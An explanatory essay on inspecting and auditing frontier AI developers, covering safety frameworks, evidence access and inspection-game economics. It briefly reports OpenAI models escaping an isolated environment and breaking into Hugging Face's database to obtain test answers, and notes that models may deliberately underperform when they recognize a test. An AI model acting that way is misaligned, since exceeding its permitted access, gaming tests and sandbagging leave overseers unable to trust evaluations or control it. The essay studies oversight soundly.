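# How regulators should inspect and audit frontier AI developers

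## What an inspector of an AI developer needs to find out

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Many of them publish a safety framework, a document that sets out which model capabilities the company treats as dangerous, how it tests for them and what it does when it finds them. California and New York passed laws in 2025 that require such a document, and a few newer laws also make developers hire auditors. In an inspection, a public authority uses its legal powers to examine a company or have it examined. In an audit, an outside body checks the company's claims and practices against a stated standard. Both are difficult because the company holds nearly all the evidence and knows its weak spots better than inspectors or auditors do.

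### One question and what would answer it

Take a question that sounds easy. A developer has trained a new model, and its own engineers have started using it to write code. Did the company first run the tests that its safety framework promises? An inspector has to establish what the company had promised, on what day staff first got hold of the model, what the testers did before that day and who approved the step. That means asking for:

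- the version of the framework in force that week (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went through five versions between February 24 and July 8, so the date matters);
- the access records that show when the first employee outside the testing team could send the model a request;
- the raw test results, with their dates, the exact copy of the model the testers used, and the time, tools and number of attempts they gave it;
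- the emails, tickets and committee minutes behind the approval (under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends, the leadership decides and a committee of the board oversees);
- conversations with the engineers who ran the tests, the manager who set the date and whoever answers for the framework, a post that Anthropic calls the Responsible Scaling Officer;
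- the staff's chat messages from the weeks before the decision.

*Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) grades sources like these by confidentiality, with organization charts and process documents low, approval emails and staff interviews medium, and system logs and test results high. Only the logs and test results settle the dates, so an inspector limited to the company's less sensitive papers cannot answer even this question. Outsiders rarely get access to more. When OpenAI admitted assessors from four organizations in November 2026, none of them could read its internal chat, according to a critic quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

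The phrase "before staff used it" is also ambiguous. Companies announce a public release, but a model can come into everyday use inside the company gradually, with no launch day. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), OpenAI describes three stages (research, internal deployment and external deployment) and requires a safety review to move from one to the next. An inspector can hold OpenAI to those stages, but the research stage carries risks of its own. In July 2026, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, two OpenAI models without their usual safeguards, one of them unreleased, escaped from an isolated environment. They broke into a database belonging to another company, Hugging Face, that held the answers to the hacking test they were taking. A developer in that position could truthfully reply that it had tested its models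 before staff used them, even though the danger came from the testing itself.

### What a developer promises

Several US laws identify frontier developers by the computation used to train a model, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) instead favors counting any general-purpose system whose performance is no more than a year behind the best. A computing threshold is easier to check than a performance threshold, which changes whenever someone releases a new best model, but performance is more closely related to how dangerous a model is.

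The frameworks look fairly alike. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are AI developers, describes a process in two steps. The developer tests whether a model crosses a capability threshold, and if it does, the developer adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is typical. It covers risks that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. For hacking, it sorts models into three tiers, the highest for a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. OpenAI commits to testing models before deployment, withholding any model whose remaining risk is too high, and recording why it accepted the risk and what would invalidate that judgment. The framework also covers responding to incidents, protecting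 unreleased models from theft and assigning responsibilities. It applies to models deployed externally but only "in some cases internally", so the inspector's easy question may fall partly outside it.

### Why so little of the risk shows from outside

Outsiders can learn about a public chatbot because users complain about it, researchers probe it and rivals compare it with their own. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that a model used only by employees leaves no such evidence, so regulators need information to oversee the company but need oversight to get that information. Employees also often work with versions that lack the public model's refusals and filters.

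A model can go from first internal use to public announcement between two of the risk reports required by California law, which has large developers report on the risks of internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, for at least six weeks before the company announced it in April 2026, according to *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026). Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed, but the company itself decides when that threshold has been met.

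Theft of a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, is even harder to see from outside, at least until the thief uses them. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model and remove its safeguards. OpenAI lists encryption, multi-party approval and detailed logging among its protections. Readers of such a list can learn which controls the company says it has, but an inspector must test the controls or read the access logs to learn whether a determined employee could get around them.

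An inspector also needs to find out which tests the developer skipped or cut short. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early to meet a launch date. An outsider cannot tell from a published score whether the testers worked for six weeks or six days.

### Five ways to examine the same test

A framework might promise that testers will give a new model 100 hacking tasks before employees may use it, and that the company will hold the model back if it completes more than 20.

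An evaluation is the test itself. The company's staff, an outside firm or a government laboratory gives the model the 100 tasks and counts the successes. The result measures how the model performs under those conditions.

An audit starts from the company's claim, for example that the model completed 12 tasks and that testing ended before staff got access. The auditor compares the dates, reads the scoring rules, may run some tasks again, and reports a conclusion. Re-running tasks is expensive, and the Frontier Model Forum finds it most useful for results that are surprising or close to a threshold. If the threshold were 20, for instance, a score of 19 would deserve a second run more than a score of 3.

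In an inspection, a public authority covers the same subjects but chooses what to examine. It can demand logs that the company would rather keep private, and it can ask about models for which the company has made no claims.

Under continuous supervision, officials would stay at the developer, with a standing login to the test results and a seat in the meeting where managers discuss them. Kwon and Casper compare this to nuclear plants, where federal inspectors work on site with real-time access to monitoring data.

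Internal auditors work for the company, but they are independent of the team that ran the tests and report to the board (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025, *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*). The company may hire an outside firm to do some or all of the work. The auditors can in principle see everything, but a regulator learns what they found only if the company shares it or the law requires disclosure.

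### What the developer knows and the regulator does not

The inspector's most obvious need is to find out how dangerous the model is. Evaluations can help if the evaluator gets a version without safeguards and enough time with it. Even then, the result is only a lower bound, which is how OpenAI treats one-time capability tests. Better tools and techniques may later draw more out of the same model, and some models may deliberately underperform when they recognize a test. The developer can therefore be wrong about its own model, and a search of its files will reveal only what it already knows.

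Testing a model reveals little about how much safety work the company did. A model may fail the hacking tasks because the company spent months on safeguards, or because the testers allowed one attempt per task and no tools. Auditors and inspectors can find out which is true from logs, staff hours, computing records and interviews. Continuous supervision is better still, since a supervisor can see a test being cut back as the launch date approaches. Homewood and colleagues warn, however, that employees may keep quiet in interviews because they fear retaliation or do not want to risk their pay.

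The regulator also does not know what the work costs. In August 2026 OpenAI estimated that its expanded monitoring adds 20% to the inference compute it monitors (inference means running a trained model), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks. To work out the cost of the monitoring, a regulator would need to know how much compute OpenAI monitors. An auditor with access to the accounts and computing records could supply that total, and one who had worked at several developers could compare their costs. The cost of delay is harder to estimate, because no record shows what a company would have earned by launching two weeks sooner. Neither an evaluation nor a check of test dates reveals these costs. A regulator needs to know them to set penalties that deter, since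 a company has a reason to skip a test if doing so saves more than it expects to pay in penalties. A developer that opposes a rule also has a reason to give a high estimate of its cost.

### Following the framework, and having a good one

A regulator can ask an auditor to check whether the company followed its own framework, which Homewood and colleagues call a compliance review, or whether the framework is good enough, which they call an adequacy review. In the hacking example, a compliance reviewer can confirm the score of 12 and the date. An adequacy reviewer would judge whether 20 is a sensible threshold and whether the tasks resemble real attacks.

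Inspectors could reasonably start with compliance, because checking it mostly takes records and patience. A reviewer judging adequacy must understand the attacks and needs a standard to judge against, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that agreed technical standards for these tests do not exist. California's law also leans toward checking compliance. It lets developers design their own risk management and leaves verification to government bodies. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that developers are given this role because they hold much of the technical expertise.

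Delaney and colleagues note that the California and New York laws require a company to comply with its plan but set no minimum standard for the plan. This rewards weak plans, because a developer that promises more has more ways to fail. Some promises cannot be broken because their wording leaves the company free to choose. For example, Homewood and colleagues cite a clause from Anthropic's 2025 framework under which the company "may" seek outside expert input before a final decision.

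Companies can also change the promise. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the AI governance research center GovAI, reports that Anthropic's first framework committed it to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. The February 2026 version separates what the company will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic argues that if careful developers paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. An auditor in January and an auditor in March would have checked the company against different promises, and both could have reported full compliance. Anthropic now commissions a roughly annual outside review of its main procedural commitments, which does not cover substantive outcomes, and arranges separate outside reviews of the reasoning in its risk reports. An inspector would also do well to report separately on whether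 the company kept its commitments and whether its reasoning about risk is sound, because many readers will take "compliant" to mean "safe".

### What sets AI developers apart

There are very few frontier AI developers. Homewood and colleagues counted 12 companies with a published safety framework in May 2025. A regulator can visit all of them every year, which restaurant and factory inspectors could not do with the businesses they oversee. But these companies are also the whole market for a specialist auditor, who cannot easily afford to lose a client.

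AI developers' products change within weeks. Brundage and colleagues expect some audit conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks of the assessment. Gomez and colleagues cite a gap of roughly 110 days between major model releases, so about three fall between one annual audit and the next. They also find that conclusions about a model's behavior go out of date fastest, those about access controls and monitoring more slowly, and those about who may approve or block a release slowest. An inspector could reasonably check the approval rules once a year and the models far more often.

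Few people can do the work. Homewood and colleagues rate specialist evaluation firms high on AI expertise and low on compliance reviews, and the big accounting firms the other way round, so they suggest pairing them. Some people also move to AI developers or government. Since working on *Trust but Verify*, one of its writers has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI.

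Finally, some of what an inspector must read would be dangerous if it leaked. An account of how a developer guards its weights against insiders could help someone steal them, so Delaney and colleagues want that part of any report to go to regulators in a confidential annex. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) recommends a similar split, with redacted summaries for the public and the sensitive detail sent through secure channels to regulators and trusted third parties. Reviewers can also misuse what they learn. Homewood and colleagues recount how an Amazon Web Services insider spotted a misconfiguration during a security compliance review and later used it to get into the bank Capital One's stored data. They propose that reviewers read the files in a controlled room under escort and that the company log every document the reviewers open.

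## How much to inspect when the firm knows more than the inspector

Even an inspector who is allowed to read every log has to decide how often to read them. Visits cost money and take up scarce experts' time, but a developer that expects no visits has a reason to skip tests. Economists have studied this choice for decades, mostly for burglars, speeding drivers and polluting factories. Their basic arithmetic applies to AI developers almost unchanged, but some of their assumptions don't hold.

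### What it takes to deter a developer

Suppose a developer can gain an amount b by skimping, for instance by cutting short the tests that its safety framework promises. A regulator inspects with probability p. An inspection finds the violation, if there is one, with probability d, and the developer then pays a penalty F. A developer that cares only about expected profit will comply when

p × d × F ≥ b.

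In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker argued that people break the law when they expect to gain more from it than from other uses of their time and resources. He used a single probability of conviction. Splitting it into the probability of an inspection, p, and the probability that the inspection detects a violation, d, is useful because a regulator can order more inspections but cannot simply order its inspectors to notice more.

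In an invented example, a month's lead over rivals is worth $300 million (b), and an inspector looking for a skipped test finds it half the time (d = 0.5). If the fine is 3% of a $50 billion turnover, or $1.5 billion, the expected fine per inspection is $750 million for a developer that skipped the test. Then p must be at least 0.4, meaning the regulator must inspect in at least two out of every five periods in which the developer could skimp. If the fine is $3 million, the expected fine is only $1.5 million even when inspection is certain, so no inspection rate is enough. A regulator limited to small fines needs another sanction, such as delaying a release. A five-month delay would cost this developer as much as the $1.5 billion fine.

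Because inspections use resources and fines only transfer money, Becker pointed out that if offenders respond only to the expected penalty, the cheapest policy is to inspect very rarely and fine very heavily. With a fine of $15 billion, the inspection probability p could fall to 0.04. But a company cannot pay more than it owns, and an inspector who visits once in 25 periods learns little about a developer that changes its practices every few months.

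The advice also depends on attitudes to risk. A large, unlikely fine deters someone who dislikes risk more than a small, likely one that costs the same on average, while the reverse is true for someone who seeks risk. The studies of seven kinds of felony that Becker cites suggested that the offenders sought risk. It is hard to say which attitude an AI company has, since its managers may have left before any fine arrives.

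### A regulator that cannot promise to come

The condition assumes that the regulator will actually inspect 40% of the time. But if the threat of inspection works, the developer complies, inspectors repeatedly find nothing, and the finance department eventually questions the need for visits. A regulator with a tight budget may therefore lack commitment, which is the ability to bind itself to inspect at a set rate even when it expects to find nothing.

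A regulator that hasn't committed to an inspection policy in advance decides each time whether a visit is worthwhile. Let q be the chance that the developer is violating the rules, d the chance that an inspection catches a violation, c the cost of an inspection and v the harm that catching a violation averts. A visit is worthwhile only if q × d × v is at least c, so q must be at least c / (d × v). With c = $5 million, d = 0.5 and v = $1 billion, q must be at least 1%.

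If the developer violates less than 1% of the time, the regulator stops inspecting. The developer notices and starts skimping, which brings the inspectors back and makes skimping unprofitable again. In the only equilibrium, the developer violates 1% of the time, which leaves the regulator indifferent between inspecting and not, and the regulator inspects 40% of the time, which leaves the developer indifferent between skimping and complying.

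What happens if the legislature doubles the fine to $3 billion? At the old inspection rate the developer would stop violating altogether. The inspectors would find nothing, the regulator would cut its visits, and the cutting would go on until the rate reached 0.2, where skimping breaks even again. The violation rate would return to 1%, because c / (d × v) does not contain F. The same two formulas give the effect of other changes:

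| Change | Inspection rate | Violation rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 1% |
| Fine doubled to $3 billion | 0.2 | 1% |
| Gain from skimping halved to $150 million | 0.2 | 1% |
| Inspection cost halved to $2.5 million | 0.4 | 0.5% |
| Detection probability raised from 0.5 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.5% |

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used a model of drivers and police to prove that higher fines do not reduce speeding once the police adjust how often they watch. Fines may reduce speeding until then, and rewards for obeying the law fail in the same way. Tsebelis argues that the result holds even if the players are slightly unsure of each other's payoffs or copy whatever worked last time. Game theorists had been analyzing inspections since the arms control debates of the 1960s, according to *Inspection games*, a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002).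 Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, note that when one AI model is trained to check another, stronger penalties for bad answers also weaken the auditor's reason to audit.

The paradox does not always hold. *Does Punishment Matter?*, a refinement of the game that draws mainly on British research, concludes that severity may affect offending, though less reliably than incentives to obey. More importantly, the paradox depends on Tsebelis's assumption that both sides choose at the same time. If the regulator can announce an inspection rate just above 0.4 and keep to it, the developer complies every time, and inspections cost an average of $2 million a period. Without commitment, society loses an average of $10 million a period, because when the regulator doesn't inspect, a 1% chance of a $1 billion harm goes unchecked, and when it does, it spends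 $5 million and still misses half the violations. Doubling the fine helps a committed regulator, because it can then inspect half as often and still face no violations. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) reaches a matching result for fraud checks on benefit and loan applications: when the auditor commits to its audit rates first, higher penalties and cheaper audits can only help.

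Before a legislature raises fines, it should ask what will make the regulator keep to its inspection rate. *Costly State Verification with Limited Commitment* (Ahmadzadeh 2026) gives reasons a regulator might be unable to commit to a rate, including political pressure and the difficulty of proving in court that someone broke a promise to act at random. A statute that fixes the number of inspections per year would help with both problems, because anyone can count inspections.

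Ahmadzadeh also describes a regulator that sets pollution standards for firms whose technology it does not know, and that cannot commit to inspecting them. It can still commit to imposing a very strict standard on any firm that asks for leniency and has not been inspected. The firm would rather shut down than meet that standard, so the regulator gains nothing by skipping the inspection. An AI law could work the same way if it barred a developer's staff from using a new model based on a low-risk claim until an inspector had confirmed the claim. An official who skipped the inspection to save $5 million would then delay a product. The drawback is that the regulator has to check every such claim, whereas one that could fully commit to inspections could check some at random and do better.

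Another weak point is that v has to be the harm as the regulator feels it. If an agency suffers only $10 million worth of blame for missing a violation, it would have to be certain of the violation before a $5 million visit was worth the cost.

### Which reports to check

A developer also makes claims, for example that a model falls below a danger threshold or that a safeguard would cost too much. Economists call this kind of problem costly state verification, in which one party knows a fact and reports it, and the other can check the report at a cost.

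In Townsend's classic 1979 version, which Ahmadzadeh summarizes, an entrepreneur privately sees what a project earned and reports the figure to an investor. The best contract looks like a loan. Say the entrepreneur owes $110. If he pays, the investor has no reason to look at the books. If he reports that the project earned only $60, the investor checks, because that report would let the entrepreneur pay less.

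For a developer, safeguards and delay take the place of the payment. In the earlier hacking test, the limit was 20 tasks out of 100. A developer that reports 35 has to hold the model back, so it has little reason to make that result up. If it reports 12, its staff can start using the model the same day. The reassuring report is therefore the one that needs checking, even though an agency's instinct is to send inspectors wherever someone has admitted a problem. However, a developer might exaggerate a danger to impress investors or to bring restrictions down on its rivals, or admit a small fault to draw attention from a larger one. Inspectors also need to return to a developer that admits a problem to see whether it fixed it, but they already know where to look.

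In Townsend's model, the investor checks every low report. Mookherjee and Png showed in 1989 that checking at random can be better when the borrower dislikes risk. With the numbers above, the regulator would check two in five of the all-clear reports, which would cost two-fifths as much as checking them all.

Claims about cost need checking for the opposite error, because a firm gains by overstating its costs. Baron and Besanko added random, costly inspections to the theory of monopoly regulation in 1984. *Mechanism Design with Costly Inspection* (Ahmadzadeh and Waizmann, 2024) studies a government that buys from a producer whose costs it does not know. Under the best scheme, the government never inspects any claim with certainty. It pays an uninspected producer just the cost the producer reported, and it pays a producer more than its cost if an inspection shows that the report was true.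 A higher reported cost does not always call for a higher chance of inspection.

The bonus for verified honesty could help where the law caps fines. If the cap is $600 million, b = $300 million and d = 0.5, the regulator would have to inspect every time. Suppose a developer that passes an inspection can release its model two weeks sooner, which is worth $150 million. A developer caught in a violation would then lose that reward and pay the fine, a total loss of $750 million, so the inspection rate could drop to 0.8.

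Sometimes the claimant wants a favorable decision and no money changes hands. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2014) consider someone who has one prize to give to one of several claimants and can check their claims at a cost. Only a claim that would win the prize is worth checking. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) assumes that the regulator has a fixed number of auditors, which is closer to the position of a real agency. Firms that make modest requests, say for emission permits, get a basic allowance and no audit. Larger requests go into a pool for random audits, where the chance of an audit rises with the size of the request. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if it told the truth and nothing if it lied. A firm in the pool that is not audited gets somewhat less than it requested, so an honest firm does better if it is audited.

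Das and colleagues arrive at a similar pattern for benefit fraud. The auditor never checks the lowest claims, and checks each of the others at a rate equal to the gain from lying divided by the penalty for it. This applies the deterrence condition to each claim separately. Suppose a developer can place its model in one of three risk tiers. Compared with the highest tier, the lowest saves it $300 million and the middle saves it $150 million, and d × F is $750 million. The regulator should then check 40% of claims to the lowest tier, 20% of claims to the middle tier and none to the highest.

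### Confessions and past conduct

Developers also find their own violations. An engineer might discover in March that a test the company reported in January never ran. Kaplow and Shavell showed in 1994 that the law can offer a discount for self-reporting without weakening deterrence. If the regulator raises p slightly, to 0.41, the expected fine for a developer that keeps quiet is $307.5 million. If the regulator charges $300 million to a developer that reports itself, the developer is better off reporting, and it still makes no profit from having skimped. The regulator no longer has to search for that violation, and repairs can start sooner.

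This works only if the threat of discovery is real. Suppose the engineer's managers think there is a 2% chance that someone will find out and the company will have to pay the $1.5 billion. They expect to lose $30 million by keeping quiet, so they will report only if the charge for reporting is lower than that. A charge that low would not deter skimping that brings in $300 million. Generous discounts therefore cannot replace inspections, and a regulator that receives few confessions cannot tell whether firms are behaving well or don't expect to be caught.

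When fines are too small to deter skimping, regulators can use firms' past conduct. In a model that Harrington published in 1988, the regulator inspects firms with a bad record more often. Suppose skimping saves a firm $10 million a quarter, the law caps the fine at $16 million, and d is 0.5. Even with an inspection every quarter, the expected fine is only $8 million, so the firm skimps. Now suppose the regulator puts any firm it catches on a watch list, inspects listed firms every quarter, and releases each one after a clean inspection. A listed firm that keeps skimping will, on average, stay on the list for two quarters and pay $16 million in fines. Complying costs it $10 million once and gets it off the list, so it complies.

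Once off the list, however, the firm has a strong incentive to skimp on compliance until inspectors catch it again. This is a poor arrangement for an AI developer, whose worst month could do most of the harm, though it may be tolerable for a pollutant whose damage adds up slowly.

### Dividing inspections within one developer

Targeting was designed for agencies that oversee thousands of firms. A regulator with perhaps six frontier developers to oversee has to decide instead where to look once inside. The deterrence condition can answer that too, if one applies it to each area of a developer's safety work separately. Call it a deep inspection when a team spends weeks on one area, going through logs and interviewing staff. With d × F at $750 million in every area, a period's inspections might look like this:

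| Area | Gain from skimping | Probability of a deep inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Tests before internal use | $300 million | 0.4 |
| Monitoring of internal use | $150 million | 0.2 |
| Protection of model weights | $75 million | 0.1 |
| Incident records | $75 million | 0.1 |

The probabilities add up to 0.8 deep inspections per developer per period. If a period is a quarter, that is about three a year for each developer and 19 for all six, which would cost roughly $96 million a year at $5 million each. Under this division, a developer that skimped everywhere at once would not expect to profit either, because it would gain $600 million and face an expected fine of the same amount.

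The inspection rates in the table don't depend on how much harm a failure would cause. Stolen weights could do far more damage than a missing incident record, yet both areas get 0.1, because the developer saves the same amount by neglecting either. Harm matters when the regulator can't inspect every area at the rate it needs. Suppose it can carry out only 0.4 deep inspections per period. If it spreads them in proportion, every area gets half the rate it needs, and the developer gains by skimping in all four. Covering some areas fully works better. The 0.4 is enough for either the tests before internal use or the other three areas together, and the regulator should choose based on which failures would be worse.

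The rates also depend on d, which will differ between areas. Missing records are easy to spot, while a gap in the protection of weights may take an expert to recognize. If inspectors find such gaps only one time in four, the inspection probability for that row doubles to 0.2. Training them to find half would have the same effect as doubling the visits.

### Economic models of AI regulation

Since 2023, several groups have built formal models of AI oversight. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023), in *Both eyes open*, ask how a government should pay the private regulators it licenses to oversee AI companies. In their model, a regulator can check seriously, which lowers its profit by 1 unit, or run a sham check that finds nothing. Companies know which kind of regulator they face, and many behave safely only under a serious one.

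Paying regulators a bounty for each violation they catch doesn't sustain serious inspection. Companies behave under a serious regulator, so it has nothing to catch and ends up at −1, while a sham regulator earns 0. Regulators drift into running shams, and companies go back to cutting corners. Bova and colleagues propose paying every regulator and taking the money back if the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behavior. With a payment of 1.2, the serious regulator ends up at 0.2 and the sham one at 0. In general, the payment has to exceed the extra cost of serious checking. This also addresses the difficulty in Tsebelis's game, where successful deterrence removes the reason to inspect, because the regulator is paid even when it catches no violations. Andreozzi (2004) let the inspector move first in Tsebelis's game, and the paper's title, *Rewarding Policemen Increases Crime*,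 also counts against bounties.

The scheme has demanding assumptions. Someone other than the private regulator must discover the violations it missed, so the government still needs its own inspectors. The payment also fails when companies cut corners no matter who is watching, because the serious regulator then misses enough violations to lose money. The simulations involve 50 regulators and 50 companies that copy whichever of their peers do best, whereas frontier developers are far fewer and plan ahead. Bova and colleagues concede that their method may fit those conditions less well.

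Singh, Rodemann and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive Aware AI Regulations*, ask which rules a regulator can enforce if it sees only a system's outputs. They imagine that a provider pays an entry fee and gets a license whose value depends on its test results. The regulator wants every provider that breaks the rule to expect a loss and stay out, and every provider that follows it to expect a profit and come in. Singh and colleagues prove that, for a rule with a fixed threshold or any other, this is possible only if a random mixture of failing systems always fails too. (The failing results must form what mathematicians call a closed, convex set.)

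Checklists usually break that condition. Suppose a developer must refuse more than 70% of dangerous requests in both biology and hacking. One of its models refuses 60% of the biology requests and 90% of the hacking requests, and the other refuses 90% and 60%, so both fail. If the developer sends each request to one of the two at random, it refuses 75% of both kinds and passes, though neither model has improved. A regulator could tighten the rule until no mixture passed, but the stricter rule would also shut out some honest developers. The theorem assumes that providers are rational and know how their own systems perform, and that the regulator cannot look inside those systems. An inspector who could see the routing code would quickly find the random routing, which is a good argument for giving inspectors access.

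Regulators can also inspect the wrong company. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyzes a market in which one firm builds a general-purpose model and others adapt it for particular uses. It finds that a weak safety standard applied only to the adapters can leave the final products less safe than no standard at all. An agency that inspects hospitals' chatbots but not the developer of the underlying model may have the same effect.

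### Where the theory breaks

The arithmetic so far assumes that a firm that skimps knows what it is risking, but developers may be sincerely mistaken. In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) assume that developers are more optimistic than society about the harm their systems will do, and that the regulator cannot observe how optimistic they are. Say a release would earn $300 million, the regulator expects $400 million of harm and the developer expects $100 million. Even if the law makes the developer pay for whatever harm occurs, it will release the system because it expects to come out ahead. A tax set in advance would have to account for the developer's optimism, and developers would understate it to pay less.

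Guerreiro and colleagues propose a two-stage solution. If the uncertainty about harm is small, the regulator allows full release. Otherwise it allows a test on a limited number of users and then, based on the results, either approves a wider release or orders the developer to withdraw the system. The regulator doesn't need to know the developer's private beliefs, because it limits the number of users directly. The solution assumes that both sides see the test results and that a release can be undone. If it can't be, as when a developer publishes a model's weights for anyone to download, the regulator has to approve or reject the release at the start. They also assume that harm during the test is proportional to the number of users, but one of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face's database had no public users.

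Large harms cause a different problem, because a developer cannot pay more than it is worth. Suppose that skipping a test adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer worth $200 billion has an expected loss of only $200 million, so it will skip the test if it gains $300 million by doing so. Guerreiro and colleagues likewise find that liability after the fact stops working when a developer's payments are capped at its sales. Inspections let the regulator punish the skipped test rather than the disaster, so the fine only has to outweigh the gain from skipping.

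That gain may still be very large. If managers believe that a month's lead will decide who dominates the industry, they might value it at $5 billion. With d = 0.5, deterring them would take a $10 billion fine even if an inspector came every time. A regulator would do better with the power to withhold permission until its own staff have seen the test results.

Regulators are least likely to know d, the probability that an inspection detects a violation. If they believe it is 0.5 and it is really 0.1, their 40% inspection rate produces an expected fine of $60 million, a fifth of what they need, and even a 100% rate would not be enough. They can't infer d from the number of findings alone, because few findings could mean either a well-behaved developer or poor inspectors. To estimate it, they can ask a developer's internal auditors to plant false records and count how many the inspectors find.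 They can also send two teams into the same area separately. Suppose the first team finds eight problems and the second finds six, with four on both lists. The first team found four of the second team's six, which suggests a detection probability of about two-thirds, and the second found four of the first team's eight, which suggests about one-half. The true figures are probably lower, since both teams are likely to miss a problem that the developer has hidden well.

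## Surprise visits or a fixed schedule

A regulator that plans to inspect a developer in two out of every five periods must also decide which two, and whether to tell the developer beforehand. The common view that inspections should be a surprise is right for much of what an AI developer does, but keeping the dates secret also makes it hard for anyone to notice if the regulator stops inspecting.

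### The case for surprise

Say a developer can save $10 million in any month by switching off part of its monitoring. An inspector sees only what is running on the day of the visit, and the fine for being caught is $60 million. The regulator has the budget for two visits a year. If it announces visits in March and September, the developer runs full monitoring in those months and saves $100 million over the other ten. If the regulator instead rolls a die every month and visits on a six, it still makes two visits a year on average, but the expected fine for switching off the monitoring is $10 million in every month, which cancels out the saving.

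The regulator has to decide at random each month whether to visit. If it secretly chose two months for its visits at the start of each year, the developer would know after the second visit that no more would come that year.

If the regulator could afford only one visit a year, it would have a one-in-twelve chance of coming each month. The expected fine would then be $5 million, so the developer would skimp all year. The regulator would do better to name six months and roll the die only in those, which would get it six months of compliance instead of none. According to *Random Inspections and Periodic Reviews* (Varas, Marinovic and Skrzypacz, 2020), Lazear's 2006 model also implies that monitoring should be predictable when it is very costly and random otherwise.

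American nursing homes show how much surprise helps. Inspectors usually arrive unannounced, but at intervals regular enough for managers to guess when. Gandhi, Olenski and Shi (2026), in *Predictably Unpredictable Inspections*, found that homes slacken after an inspection and work harder as the next one approaches, and that patients' survival follows the same pattern. They estimate that unpredictable timing adds as much effort as 10% more inspections would, a real but modest gain. Chen and Dillender, in *Government Monitoring of Health Care Quality*, found that homes also prepare in ways that do not last, by adding staff, admitting fewer patients and temporarily discharging more of them. A developer could similarly take a risky internal model offline for the week of an inspection.

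The die example assumed that an inspector sees only the present. Logs weaken that assumption, because an inspector who arrives in June can read what the developer did in February. If the developer cannot edit or delete the logs, keeping the choice of records secret matters more than keeping the date of the visit secret.

### A regulator that cannot bind itself

In the one-shot game of the previous section, a regulator without commitment had to accept some violations. Achim and Knoepfle (2024) show in *Relational enforcement* that such a regulator can do better in a relationship that lasts for years.

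In their model, the firm is at each moment either compliant or not, and only the firm can see which. From time to time an event occurs that can change the firm's state. At an AI developer, this might be a software update that breaks a filter, or a new team getting access to the weights. After such an event, a firm that is making an effort is usually compliant, and a firm that is making none is non-compliant. Nothing changes between events, so effort in March can still affect whether the firm is compliant in June. The firm reports its state to the regulator, which can check the report only by paying for an inspection. The regulator can also fine the firm, up to the point where the firm would rather close down.

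The best arrangement for the regulator has two phases. While the firm reports that it is compliant, it pays nothing and the regulator inspects at fixed intervals. When the firm reports a breach, inspections stop and the firm pays a lump sum and then a steady fine until it reports that it is compliant again. If an inspector catches the firm in a false report, the regulator imposes the maximum penalty.

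Suppose effort costs the firm $100 million a year and the regulator can make it lose at most $1.5 billion. Events come once a year on average, effort leads to compliance nine times in ten, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. The model's formulas then give an inspection every 11 months and a steady fine of about $130 million a year. The lump sum for reporting a breach is close to zero just after an inspection, about $76 million halfway to the next and about $197 million just before it.

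The lump sum has to rise to make waiting unprofitable. Otherwise, a firm in breach would be tempted to keep quiet and hope that the next event restores compliance before the inspector arrives. Inspections can stop during a reported breach because no firm would pay these fines for a breach it did not have. Achim and Knoepfle note that the US Environmental Protection Agency similarly reduces penalties for firms that disclose violations early and suspends inspections until those firms are back in compliance.

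The model has only one kind of breach, though, and in that respect it fits AI developers badly. If a developer reported that someone had copied its weights, the regulator would want people on site that day to learn how much the thief took.

In this arrangement the firm always tells the truth, so the regulator is again tempted to skip its visits. A fixed schedule prevents this because the firm would notice a missed visit, conclude that the regulator had lost interest, and stop making an effort. That would be far worse for the regulator than making the visit. If the dates are random and secret, the firm cannot tell whether an unusually long gap is due to chance or means that the regulator has given up.

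Achim and Knoepfle prove that the regulator then gains nothing from randomness. A regulator will randomize the inspection date only if every possible date leaves it equally well off in the long run. It would therefore do just as well by always choosing the earliest of those dates, which amounts to following a schedule. The same holds in the one-time setting that Ahmadzadeh studied.

With the same numbers, a regulator that could commit to random visits would need only one every 27 months on average. This matches the deterrence condition from the previous section. A firm that hides a breach saves about $122 million a year in fines, but if an inspector catches it, it loses about $278 million more than an honest firm would. A 44% chance of a visit per year makes the expected loss equal to the savings. At $5 million per inspection, the discounted cost of all future visits is about $20 million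 with random dates and $45 million with fixed ones.

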